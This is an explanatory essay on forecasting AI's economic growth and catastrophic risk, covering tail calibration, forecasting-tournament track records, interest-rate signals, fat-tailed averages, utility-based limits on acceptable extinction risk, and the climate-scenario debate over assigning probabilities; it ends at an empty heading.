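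In one of their examples, restated here in degrees, a forecaster passes the ordinary calibration check but fails this one. The temperature in her town is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Every morning she tosses a coin. On heads she says the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and on tails anywhere between 0 and 20.

After heads, the temperature always falls in the upper half of her range, and after tails, in the lower half. These errors cancel out, so over many days a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of her range. But she gives temperatures above 9 degrees a 5 percent chance after heads and a 55 percent chance after tails. That averages 30 percent, though such temperatures occur on only 10 percent of days.

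Allen and colleagues found a similar fault in real forecasts, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and rainfall measurements from 112 European weather stations. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, one using a thin-tailed distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes. The thin-tailed version scored about 1 percent better on the continuous ranked probability score but was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain. Anyone choosing by average score would therefore have picked the worse method for predicting floods.

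Even with so much data, the results for the better tail were not entirely clear. Only about 0.5 percent of days, or roughly 400 cases, had more than 15 millimetres of rain. At that threshold, the method easily passed the test for severity but narrowly failed a test of how often heavy rain occurred, at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.04).

### Training a model to get its tail right

Developers can try to correct a model's tail if it is wrong. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score that a model minimises during training. They tested this on wind speed forecasts for 124 British weather stations, counting speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme.

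In the simplest of their three models, the penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65 percent but increased overall miscalibration by 187 percent. The model's overall calibration had been good to begin with, though, and in absolute terms the tail improved by more than overall calibration worsened. In a neural network, the same penalty improved tail calibration by only 2 percent on average, but a weighted score like the one above improved it by 49 percent.

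Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times without any penalty, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same overall accuracy and calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly calibrated. A developer who looked only at the usual measures couldn't have told them apart.

The training data covered 21 months, which works out to at most about 2,000 cases of extreme wind. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger winds but didn't have enough data. For AI catastrophes, there are no cases at all, so the count of events divided by the sum of forecast probabilities is zero for both forecasters (0 / 0.03 and 0 / 0.0038). There are also no outcomes for checking severity, so nobody can calculate the penalty or train a model with it.

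### Track records on nearer questions

People who forecast extinction also have track records on questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but they differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. It is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

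| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprisingly fast improvement in language models. If we treat them as one event and use each group's average probability, they favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

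On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may simply expect faster technological change in every field, which would have made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

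Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and another that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts "no change" will have an excellent record until the economy enters a new regime, and will then be wrong.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Even if we could be sure that the participants with the best near-term accuracy were the ones to trust about extinction, this wouldn't help us choose between high and low estimates, because those participants don't share a distinctive view.

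Newer evidence on AI forecasts is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were about right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, apparently in part because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says recent results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters within the same group also disagree widely. Median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems were low, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of them by 2030.

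Some of these questions resolve quickly enough to build a record within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question about the longest software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. We can use the results to judge who understands AI progress, but not who is right about the risk of losing control of AI.

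### Paying people to agree with skilled forecasters

Another substitute, called reciprocal scoring, lets organisers pay forecasters as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the event. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely her answer matches the other group's median. If she expects the other group to try to be accurate, her best guess at its answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth. The tournament used a form of this, with bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts.

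The method works only if the forecaster has no reason to think the others are wrong. If her penalty is (*r* − *m*)², where *m* is the other group's median, her best answer *r* is whatever she expects *m* to be, even if she believes the true probability is different. Suppose she has discovered a flaw in a safety technique that everyone else trusts, and now believes the risk is 10 percent. If she expects the other group to say 0.4 percent, she minimises her penalty by saying 0.4 percent too. The organisers would most like to know what she has discovered, but the method rewards her for leaving it out of her forecast.

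Two groups can also agree because they share a bias. In the tournament's surveys of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was 600,000 times higher when people answered in percentages than when they answered in odds. Two groups answering in the same format would still match each other well.

Questions about other people's judgements are also easy to misread. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. Someone who answers "20 percent" for rapid progress could be certain that a fifth of the panel will choose it, or could think there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will. The answer is a probability of rapid progress only in the second case. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem,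 according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets reflect the forecasts of people with money at stake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up.

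A calculation shows how similar the two effects are. Suppose a bond pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. To keep the numbers simple, assume that people aren't impatient and that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If everyone is sure that incomes will grow by 2.5 percent a year, the real interest rate is 2.5 percent.

If investors see a 14 percent chance of explosive growth of 15 percent a year, the bond loses nearly 14 percent of its value, because with that growth the dollar would go to someone 66 times as rich as today, who would hardly need it. The interest rate rises by half a point, to 3.0 percent. If investors instead see a 14 percent chance of extinction before the bond pays out, it loses 14 percent of its value and the rate rises by the same amount. An observer who sees the rate rise can't tell whether investors have become hopeful or afraid.

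The half point is also hard to distinguish from the effects of government deficits and central bank policy. Spread over 75 years, the tournament's estimates of extinction risk would add far less to the yearly rate, about 0.04 percentage points for a 3 percent risk and 0.005 for a 0.38 percent risk. Bond yields often move by more than either amount in a day. But interest rates could provide evidence about much higher estimates. If investors saw a 50 percent chance of extinction within 30 years, the rate in this example would be more than two points higher.

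Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) looked for such effects around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US yields tended to fall, which in their model means that investors either expected less growth or saw a lower chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad. This is evidence against the idea that investors suddenly came to see a boom or a catastrophe as more likely. It doesn't show whether investors are right, and they have no better record of forecasting extinction than anyone else.

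### How much early data can change a forecast

Growth figures will eventually show which regime the economy is in, but probably not early. In the Anthropic scenarios, almost all the divergence comes after 2027. The table shows how long it would take to distinguish two growth paths with odds of 20 to 1, if growth varies independently each year around its path with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

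| Gap between the paths | Years of data needed (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 54 |
| 1 point | 13 |
| 3 points (modest and substantial scenarios in 2030) | 1.5 |
| 13 points (modest and extreme scenarios in 2030) | less than 1 |

Doubling the gap between the paths cuts the time needed to tell them apart to a quarter. A year of data barely helps distinguish the paths until they are far apart, when one year is enough. By then, a government has little time left to prepare.

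Bayes' rule shows how far a forecaster should change her mind in the meantime:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if growth will be explosive}}{\text{probability of the evidence if growth will stay ordinary}}$$

The forecaster in the worked example gives explosive growth a 14 percent chance, or odds of 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163. Suppose she expects 2028 growth of 2.5 percent on the ordinary path and 3.5 percent at the start of an explosive one. If growth turns out to be 3.5 percent, that result is 1.25 times as likely on the explosive path, given a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Her odds rise to 0.163 × 1.25 = 0.203, and her probability rises to 17 percent. If growth is 2.5 percent instead, her probability falls to 11.5 percent. Even a result that exactly matches her forecast for one of the paths changes her probability by only about three points.

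An event much more likely in one regime than in the other is better evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will do most AI research without human help by 2028 if growth will be explosive, and a 10 percent chance if it won't. If this happens, her probability of explosive growth rises from 14 to 49 percent. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 6.7 percent. Because that is below 10 percent, the top of her published range drops from 13.3 to 5.2 percent growth, as explained earlier. She should write down the 60 and 10 percent estimates before 2028, because people easily come to believe they expected whatever happened.

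For catastrophe, the best early indicators mostly concern how capable AI is. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, and if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.09.

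A reader who trusts both groups equally would start with a 1.7 percent chance of extinction by AI, the average of their forecasts, 0.38 and 3 percent. She would raise it to 2.7 percent if Bostrom says yes and lower it to 1.6 percent if he says no. Both updates assume that the group better at predicting AI's abilities is also better at judging whether AI will kill everyone, and no answer in 2030 can test that assumption.

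## Why averages are governed by the extremes

The expected value of a forecast about AI and the economy depends mostly on outcomes the forecaster considers unlikely, and more so the further ahead she looks. A chance of extinction adds another difficulty, because economic output can't measure the loss.

### How compounding separates the mean from the median

The forecaster in the worked example gives ordinary growth an 86 percent chance and explosive growth a 14 percent chance. Her median growth rate is 2.8 percent and her mean is 4.3 percent, only 1.5 percentage points apart. The gap between them is much larger if she forecasts the size of the economy instead. Suppose the growth rate stays constant, whatever it turns out to be. After twenty years, an economy growing by 2.5 percent a year is 1.6 times its original size, and one growing by 15 percent is 16 times.

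| Years ahead | Median size (today = 1) | Mean size | Share of the mean that comes from explosive growth | Steady growth that would produce the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 34% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 64% | 7.3% |
| 40 | 3.0 | 66 | 96% | 11.0% |

After twenty years, the economy has an 86 percent chance of being smaller than the mean. To reach the mean, it would have to grow by 7.3 percent a year, which falls in the low-probability range between the two peaks of her forecast. Sytsma's simulation for RAND had a similar gap between its average run and its typical one.

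The mean is also more sensitive than the median to the probability she assigns to explosive growth. If she raises that probability from 14 to 15 percent, the mean size after twenty years rises by 4 percent and the median by half a percent.

The order of the calculation also matters. If she averages the growth rates first and then compounds the average, 4.25 percent, for twenty years, she gets an economy 2.3 times today's size. The correct mean is 4.1 times today's size, because fast growth adds more to the final size than slow growth takes away.

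### When the mean has no stable value

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, describe the same effect in pandemics, where a small error in the growth rate of infections becomes a huge error in the number of deaths. In their model, a quantity *X* grows at an uncertain rate *r*:

$$X_t = X_0\,e^{rt}$$

If *r* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*λ*, very high rates are rare. But the chance that *X* grows by more than a factor of *x* is

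$$P\!\left(\frac{X_t}{X_0} > x\right) = P\!\left(r > \frac{\ln x}{t}\right) = x^{-\lambda/t}$$

This is a power law, the standard example of a fat tail. Its exponent, *α* = *λ*/*t*, shrinks over time, which makes the tail fatter. When *α* falls to 1, the mean becomes infinite.

Suppose an economy grows at a constant, continuously compounded rate that is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.5 percent. The chance that the rate is above 15 percent is only 1 in 400. After twenty years, the mean size of the economy is double today's. After forty years, the median size is only double today's, but the mean is infinite because the economy's size rises with the growth rate as fast as the probability of that rate falls.

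No real economy can be infinitely large, so a forecaster would have to limit growth. If she counts any rate above 10 percent as 10 percent, the mean size after forty years is 5 times today's. With a limit of 20 percent it is 9 times, and with 30 percent it is 13 times. The mean therefore depends mostly on the limit she picks. With the bell curves of the worked example, the mean is finite even without a limit. But nobody knows whether growth under AI has an exponential tail, and she can't determine which tail is right from a century and a half of growth near 2 percent.

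When the tail is fat, more data does little to make an average reliable. For a power law with an exponent of about 1.13, Taleb and colleagues calculate that an average of a hundred trillion observations is only as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They recommend against forecasting the mean of anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied deaths from major pandemics over 2,500 years and estimated an exponent below 1. With a tail that fat, no number of past pandemics would give a usable average.

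### The chance of a disaster and its size

The probability that an outcome will cross a threshold does not measure how far past it the outcome will go. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), a trader tells his boss that the market will probably go up, and the boss is angry to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet would be consistent if, for example, the market had a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent, because its average change would be a loss of 2.3 percent.

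Taleb compares two quantities for a threshold *K*:

$$I_1 = \int_K^\infty x\,f(x)\,dx, \qquad I_2 = K \cdot P(X > K)$$

*I*<sub>1</sub> is the contribution to the average from all outcomes beyond the threshold. *I*<sub>2</sub> is what that contribution would be if every such outcome only just crossed it. For a bell curve, the two are nearly equal at high thresholds. At three standard deviations above the mean of a standard bell curve, *I*<sub>1</sub> is only 9 percent larger. For a power law, the ratio approaches

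$$\frac{I_1}{I_2} \to \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

which is 2 if *α* is 2 and nearly 8 if *α* is 1.15. A power law also has no typical disaster. With an exponent of 2, disasters that kill more than a thousand people kill two thousand on average, and those that kill more than a million kill two million on average.

Two forecasts of AI growth can differ in the same way. Suppose a second forecaster agrees with the one in the worked example about everything except the speed of explosive growth, which she expects to average 25 percent a year instead of 15. She puts the chance of growth above 10 percent at 14 percent, and the original forecaster puts it at 13 percent. But her mean size for the economy after twenty years is 15 times today's, while the original forecaster's is 4.1 times. In a tournament with only the threshold question, the two forecasts would look nearly identical.

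Taleb's distinction matters a lot for a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, which could mean anywhere from about 800 million deaths to 8 billion. It matters less for extinction, where the death toll is by definition everyone alive.

### The forecasters' reply

Taleb and colleagues call it a "masquerade" to assess extreme risks with forecasting tournaments, which score yes-or-no questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, replies that the tournaments were never designed for extreme risks. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and experts chose questions about events with roughly a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's programme had Brier scores 25 to 70 percent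 lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with secret information.

They argue that accuracy and caution are separate choices. A more accurate forecaster gives fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise the alarm in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. The government has to decide whether to catch half of the threats or to catch nearly all of them and accept many more false alarms.

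Tetlock and colleagues concede that this advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how quickly. But they also see a gap in the opposing argument. Taleb and colleagues want proof that an activity is harmless when it could cause a disaster that spreads and multiplies, yet they accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Telling frivolous claims from serious ones requires judging how likely they are. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

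They are right, and their point applies to AI, because a government can't guard against every danger that someone has imagined. Taleb's objection still holds for growth, because a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge how fast an explosive economy would grow.

### Why extinction doesn't fit on a GDP chart

GDP per person is undefined when nobody is left, which is a problem for the Dallas Fed's purple line. The measure is also misleading for catastrophes that leave survivors, because it can rise when many people die. Suppose a world of 8 billion people produces $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 per person. If a catastrophe kills 90 percent of them and halves production, GDP per person rises fivefold, to $62,500.

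If production stops after extinction, total GDP has a defined value of zero, but averaging it gives absurd results. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example adds a 3 percent chance of extinction, with a GDP of zero, and scales down her other probabilities to make room. The mean size of the economy after twenty years falls from 4.07 to 3.95 times today's. The mean would fall by the same amount if she instead lowered the chance of explosive growth from 14 to 13.3 percent, so judged by mean GDP, a 3 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than that small change.

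GDP leaves out most of what people would lose in a catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on the amounts people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so people value a year of life at roughly six times what they spend in it.

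### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists compare wealth with survival by means of a utility function, which gives each level of consumption a score for how good life is. Jones uses

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(c) = \bar{u} + \ln c \ \text{ if } \gamma = 1$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. The larger *γ* is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Being dead scores zero, and the constant *ū* raises the score for being alive above that. To make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, life today must score 6, so *ū* must be 6 in the logarithmic case, 7 if *γ* is 2 and 6.5 if *γ* is 3.

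With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 points. If *γ* is 2, the utility function is 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling today's consumption then adds half a point, and utility stays below 7 however high consumption rises. Economists call such a function bounded above.

Suppose a technology would multiply everyone's consumption by *G* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth using if (1 − *δ*)*u*(*G*) is greater than *u*(1), so the break-even risk is

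$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{u(1)}{u(G)} = 1 - \frac{6}{u(G)}$$

| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even risk, logarithmic | If *γ* = 2 | If *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| infinity | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The choice of utility function changes the estimated value of a doubling by less than a factor of two, but it almost entirely determines the estimated value of the enormous gains that some people expect from AI. If utility is bounded, the fat upper tail of growth, which dominated average GDP, has little effect on average utility.

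These figures are too generous to AI, because consumption would have grown anyway and the gains would take time to arrive. Jones allows for both. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and gives each future year about 2 percent less weight than the one before. With *γ* = 2, total welfare at a growth rate *g* is

$$U = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+g}$$

This is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Some of his other results are much higher:

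| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also cures enough diseases to raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When utility is bounded, that gain justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does, because longer lives directly offset the years that extinction might take away. Anyone who expects AI to bring both growth and medical progress should therefore not use the first column as a limit.

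Jones prefers the bounded utility functions because logarithmic utility implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He also points out that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and would therefore set lower limits on acceptable risk than he does.

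### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government may also be able to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year.

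That depends on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify spending about half a percent of GDP. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations.

The Covid comparison is weaker support than the value of a life. At $10 million per life, a 0.3 percent risk of death would have justified spending more than 30 percent of GDP, so either the country spent far too little or the usual value of a life is too high for this purpose. One reason for the gap may be that Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years left to live.

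Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions. In their main case, growth is 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and 30 percent after a benevolent one. A takeover by an AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing kills everyone immediately, even if the AI isn't hostile. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and their equivalent of *γ* set to 1.5, people should accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of extinction. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent by mistake.) The limit is 45 percent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent if *γ* is 2.

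The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent for the same *γ*, mainly because the two papers value life differently. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar. In their main case, people therefore already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value in their main case raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

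Their estimates of what people should pay for safety are less affected by this problem because they use logarithmic utility, which makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption. In the model, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The model assumes growth of 30 percent a year, so the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption after about seven years. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to what a country with ordinary growth should spend.

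The discount rate also has a large effect. In the main case, people should accept certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life that far away counts for 0.3 percent as much as a year now. Readers who think future people matter as much as present ones have reason to reject that result.

### The dismal theorem

Expected utility can also be infinite when people don't know how widely outcomes vary. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in 2009 in work on climate change, and his result is known as the dismal theorem.

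Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. A forecaster who knows the curve's standard deviation gives a fall of five standard deviations a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the standard deviation from ten past observations, the true value may be larger than her estimate. Averaging over the possible values gives her a Student's *t*-distribution, which has a fatter tail, and raises the chance of a fall that large to about 1 in 3,700.

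The infinity appears when she combines this tail with a utility function such as 7 − 1/*c*, which has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero. If log consumption falls by *y*, the loss of utility grows like *e<sup>y</sup>*. The tail of a bell curve shrinks faster than that, so the average loss is finite. The tail of the *t*-distribution shrinks only like a power of *y*, and the average loss is infinite:

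$$\int^\infty e^{y}\,e^{-y^2/2}\,dy < \infty, \qquad \int^\infty e^{y}\,y^{-11}\,dy = \infty$$

Taken literally, the theorem means people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk slightly. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that it holds only if the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and correct its course in time. Everyday behaviour is also evidence against an infinite loss, since people risk their lives for a small convenience whenever they drive to a shop.

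An analyst can always remove the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor. Weitzman, who didn't defend the infinity as a real quantity, argued that the answer then depends on the floor. With the function above, a 1 in 3,700 chance of falling to a hundredth of today's consumption lowers expected utility by 0.03 points. The same chance of falling to a ten-thousandth lowers it by 2.7 points, nearly half the total value of life today. There is little evidence for choosing between such floors.

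The theorem applies to AI only by analogy. It is about someone who has seen a few draws from a distribution and must guess its spread, but nobody has seen any draws from an explosive economy or an AI takeover. Extinction doesn't produce an infinite loss in Jones's models either, because death has a utility of zero. An infinite loss would have to come from survivors in extreme poverty, and under the utility function 7 − 1/*c*, life below a seventh of today's consumption is already worse than death. However, Nordhaus's hope that society could correct its course is weaker for a takeover that people can't reverse.

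Results for AI also depend on an arbitrary limit, and this dependence can favour taking the risk as well as avoiding it. When Growiec and Prettner set their equivalent of *γ* to 0.7, rapid growth makes expected welfare infinite in many of their cases, which implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. That conclusion is as poor a guide to policy as one based on an infinite loss.

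### What to report instead of one average

A forecaster can give results for each regime separately. In the worked example, there is an 86 percent chance of ordinary growth, which would typically leave the economy at 1.6 times its present size after twenty years, and a 14 percent chance of explosive growth, which would typically leave it at 16 times. The forecaster should give a catastrophe its own probability and describe who would die, without giving a GDP figure.

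If readers need an average, a forecaster can count every outcome above a stated cut-off as equal to the cut-off. The mean size of the economy after twenty years is 2.2 times today's with a cut-off of 5 times, 2.8 times with a cut-off of 10, and 4.1 times with no cut-off. Publishing all three means lets readers see how much of the average comes from the largest outcomes.

When a forecast informs a decision, she can show how the answer changes with the probability of catastrophe and the utility function. Suppose a government must choose between guaranteed ordinary growth without advanced AI and developing advanced AI, with a 14 percent chance of explosive growth and some risk of extinction. The table compares the two options by consumption after twenty years, using Jones's utility functions and three of the earlier risk estimates: the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the AI experts' 3 percent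 and the AI researchers' 10 percent.

| Utility function | Highest acceptable risk (arithmetic) | Worth it at 0.38%? | At 3%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 4.7% | yes | yes | no |
| *γ* = 2 | 1.2% | yes | no | no |
| *γ* = 3 | 0.41% | barely | no | no |

The estimates aren't fully comparable, because the first two are for extinction by 2100 and the third includes a permanent loss of human power. The table also omits medical benefits, which could raise the limits a lot. Still, it shows which disagreements matter for this choice. Doubling the chance of explosive growth to 28 percent would roughly double each limit but wouldn't change any "no" to a "yes".

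## How to state and draw the range

Readers can't use a forecast with several regimes unless they know how likely each one is. Yet many scenarios come without probabilities, including the three that Korinek and colleagues published for Anthropic. Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and most of their arguments apply to AI.

### The climate dispute over probabilities

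In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios followed four storylines about population, technology and trade, and six of the scenarios served as illustrations. The IPCC warned that no scenario was the most likely and gave none a probability. It explained that the team chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one that readers could mistake for the best guess. The IPCC's *Scenarios*, published in 2001, adds that nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to structural changes in society.

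The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that the world must first assess how likely warming is. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. They wrote in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

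Schneider (2006) argued in *Climate Change* that if scientists refuse to give odds, politicians will guess what the scientists think. The IPCC had projected warming of about 1.5 to 6 degrees by 2100, a range he considered to run from significant to catastrophic change. He argued that politicians choosing between spending on climate, housing and health research need to know which part of that range is likely. A large asteroid could cause mass extinction, but nobody makes asteroid defence the top priority because the odds of a strike are about 1 in 100 million a year.

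Other researchers had to guess how likely the IPCC's scenarios were. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, a review of how people make and use scenarios, found that many later studies estimated probabilities by counting the scenarios or by assuming that every value in their range was equally likely. The results of counting depend on how the scenarios are grouped. Three of the six illustrative scenarios are versions of one of the four storylines, so counting scenarios gives that storyline a probability of one half, while counting storylines gives it one quarter.

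Anthropic's three scenarios leave readers with the same problem. Someone who treats them as equally likely gives 15 percent growth a one in three chance and expects 7.7 percent growth in 2030, the average of the three. Someone who picks the middle scenario expects 5.4 percent, and Korinek and colleagues endorsed neither forecast.

### The danger of false precision

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) explains why a probability can do harm. It describes climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Probabilities collected from experts may then describe the world badly, and officials tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their politics. Readers also treat a published number as a fact about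 the world.

AI growth meets all three conditions. Economists disagree about whether people will remain essential to production, Sytsma described the most influential inputs to his RAND simulation as speculative, and the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on the utility function.

The economist Charles Manski calls forecasting more definitely than the evidence allows "incredible certitude". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists some of the practices he includes, such as premature or exaggerated media reporting and treating a prediction as true because most people accept it. Researchers give in to incredible certitude because the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds it throughout the American climate debate.

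Manski's argument counts against an unexplained "14 percent", but not against using numbers. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he complained that researchers had recognised the pandemic's uncertainties in words but had not measured them well. A set of scenarios accompanied only by a warning that the future is uncertain has the same fault.

The IPCC (2007) was still describing both positions without choosing between them. The Climate Change Science Program did choose, and found the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, or very few, and weakest for complex narratives. Probabilities are also more valuable when a scenario has many different users, who can't question its developers in person.

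By that standard, published scenarios of AI growth should have probabilities, because their best-known output is a single number, GDP, and their users include ministries, investors and newspaper readers. The case for probabilities is weaker for a detailed story about which companies lead and which laws pass, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

The exact path of a line on a chart has almost no chance of occurring, so a scenario's probability has to cover a class of similar futures. The Climate Change Science Program calls this a "thick slice" of future conditions around each scenario. Anthropic's extreme scenario could represent all futures in which growth exceeds 10 percent in 2030. Without such a boundary, two forecasters who both give a probability of 14 percent may be describing different events.

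Some opponents of using probabilities also worry that a forecast can change what it predicts. A high probability of catastrophe, for example, might persuade governments to prevent one. But the Climate Change Science Program points out that a frightening scenario can do the same without a number, so all scenarios need care. The forecaster should say whether her probability assumes that governments respond.

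### Planning without agreed probabilities

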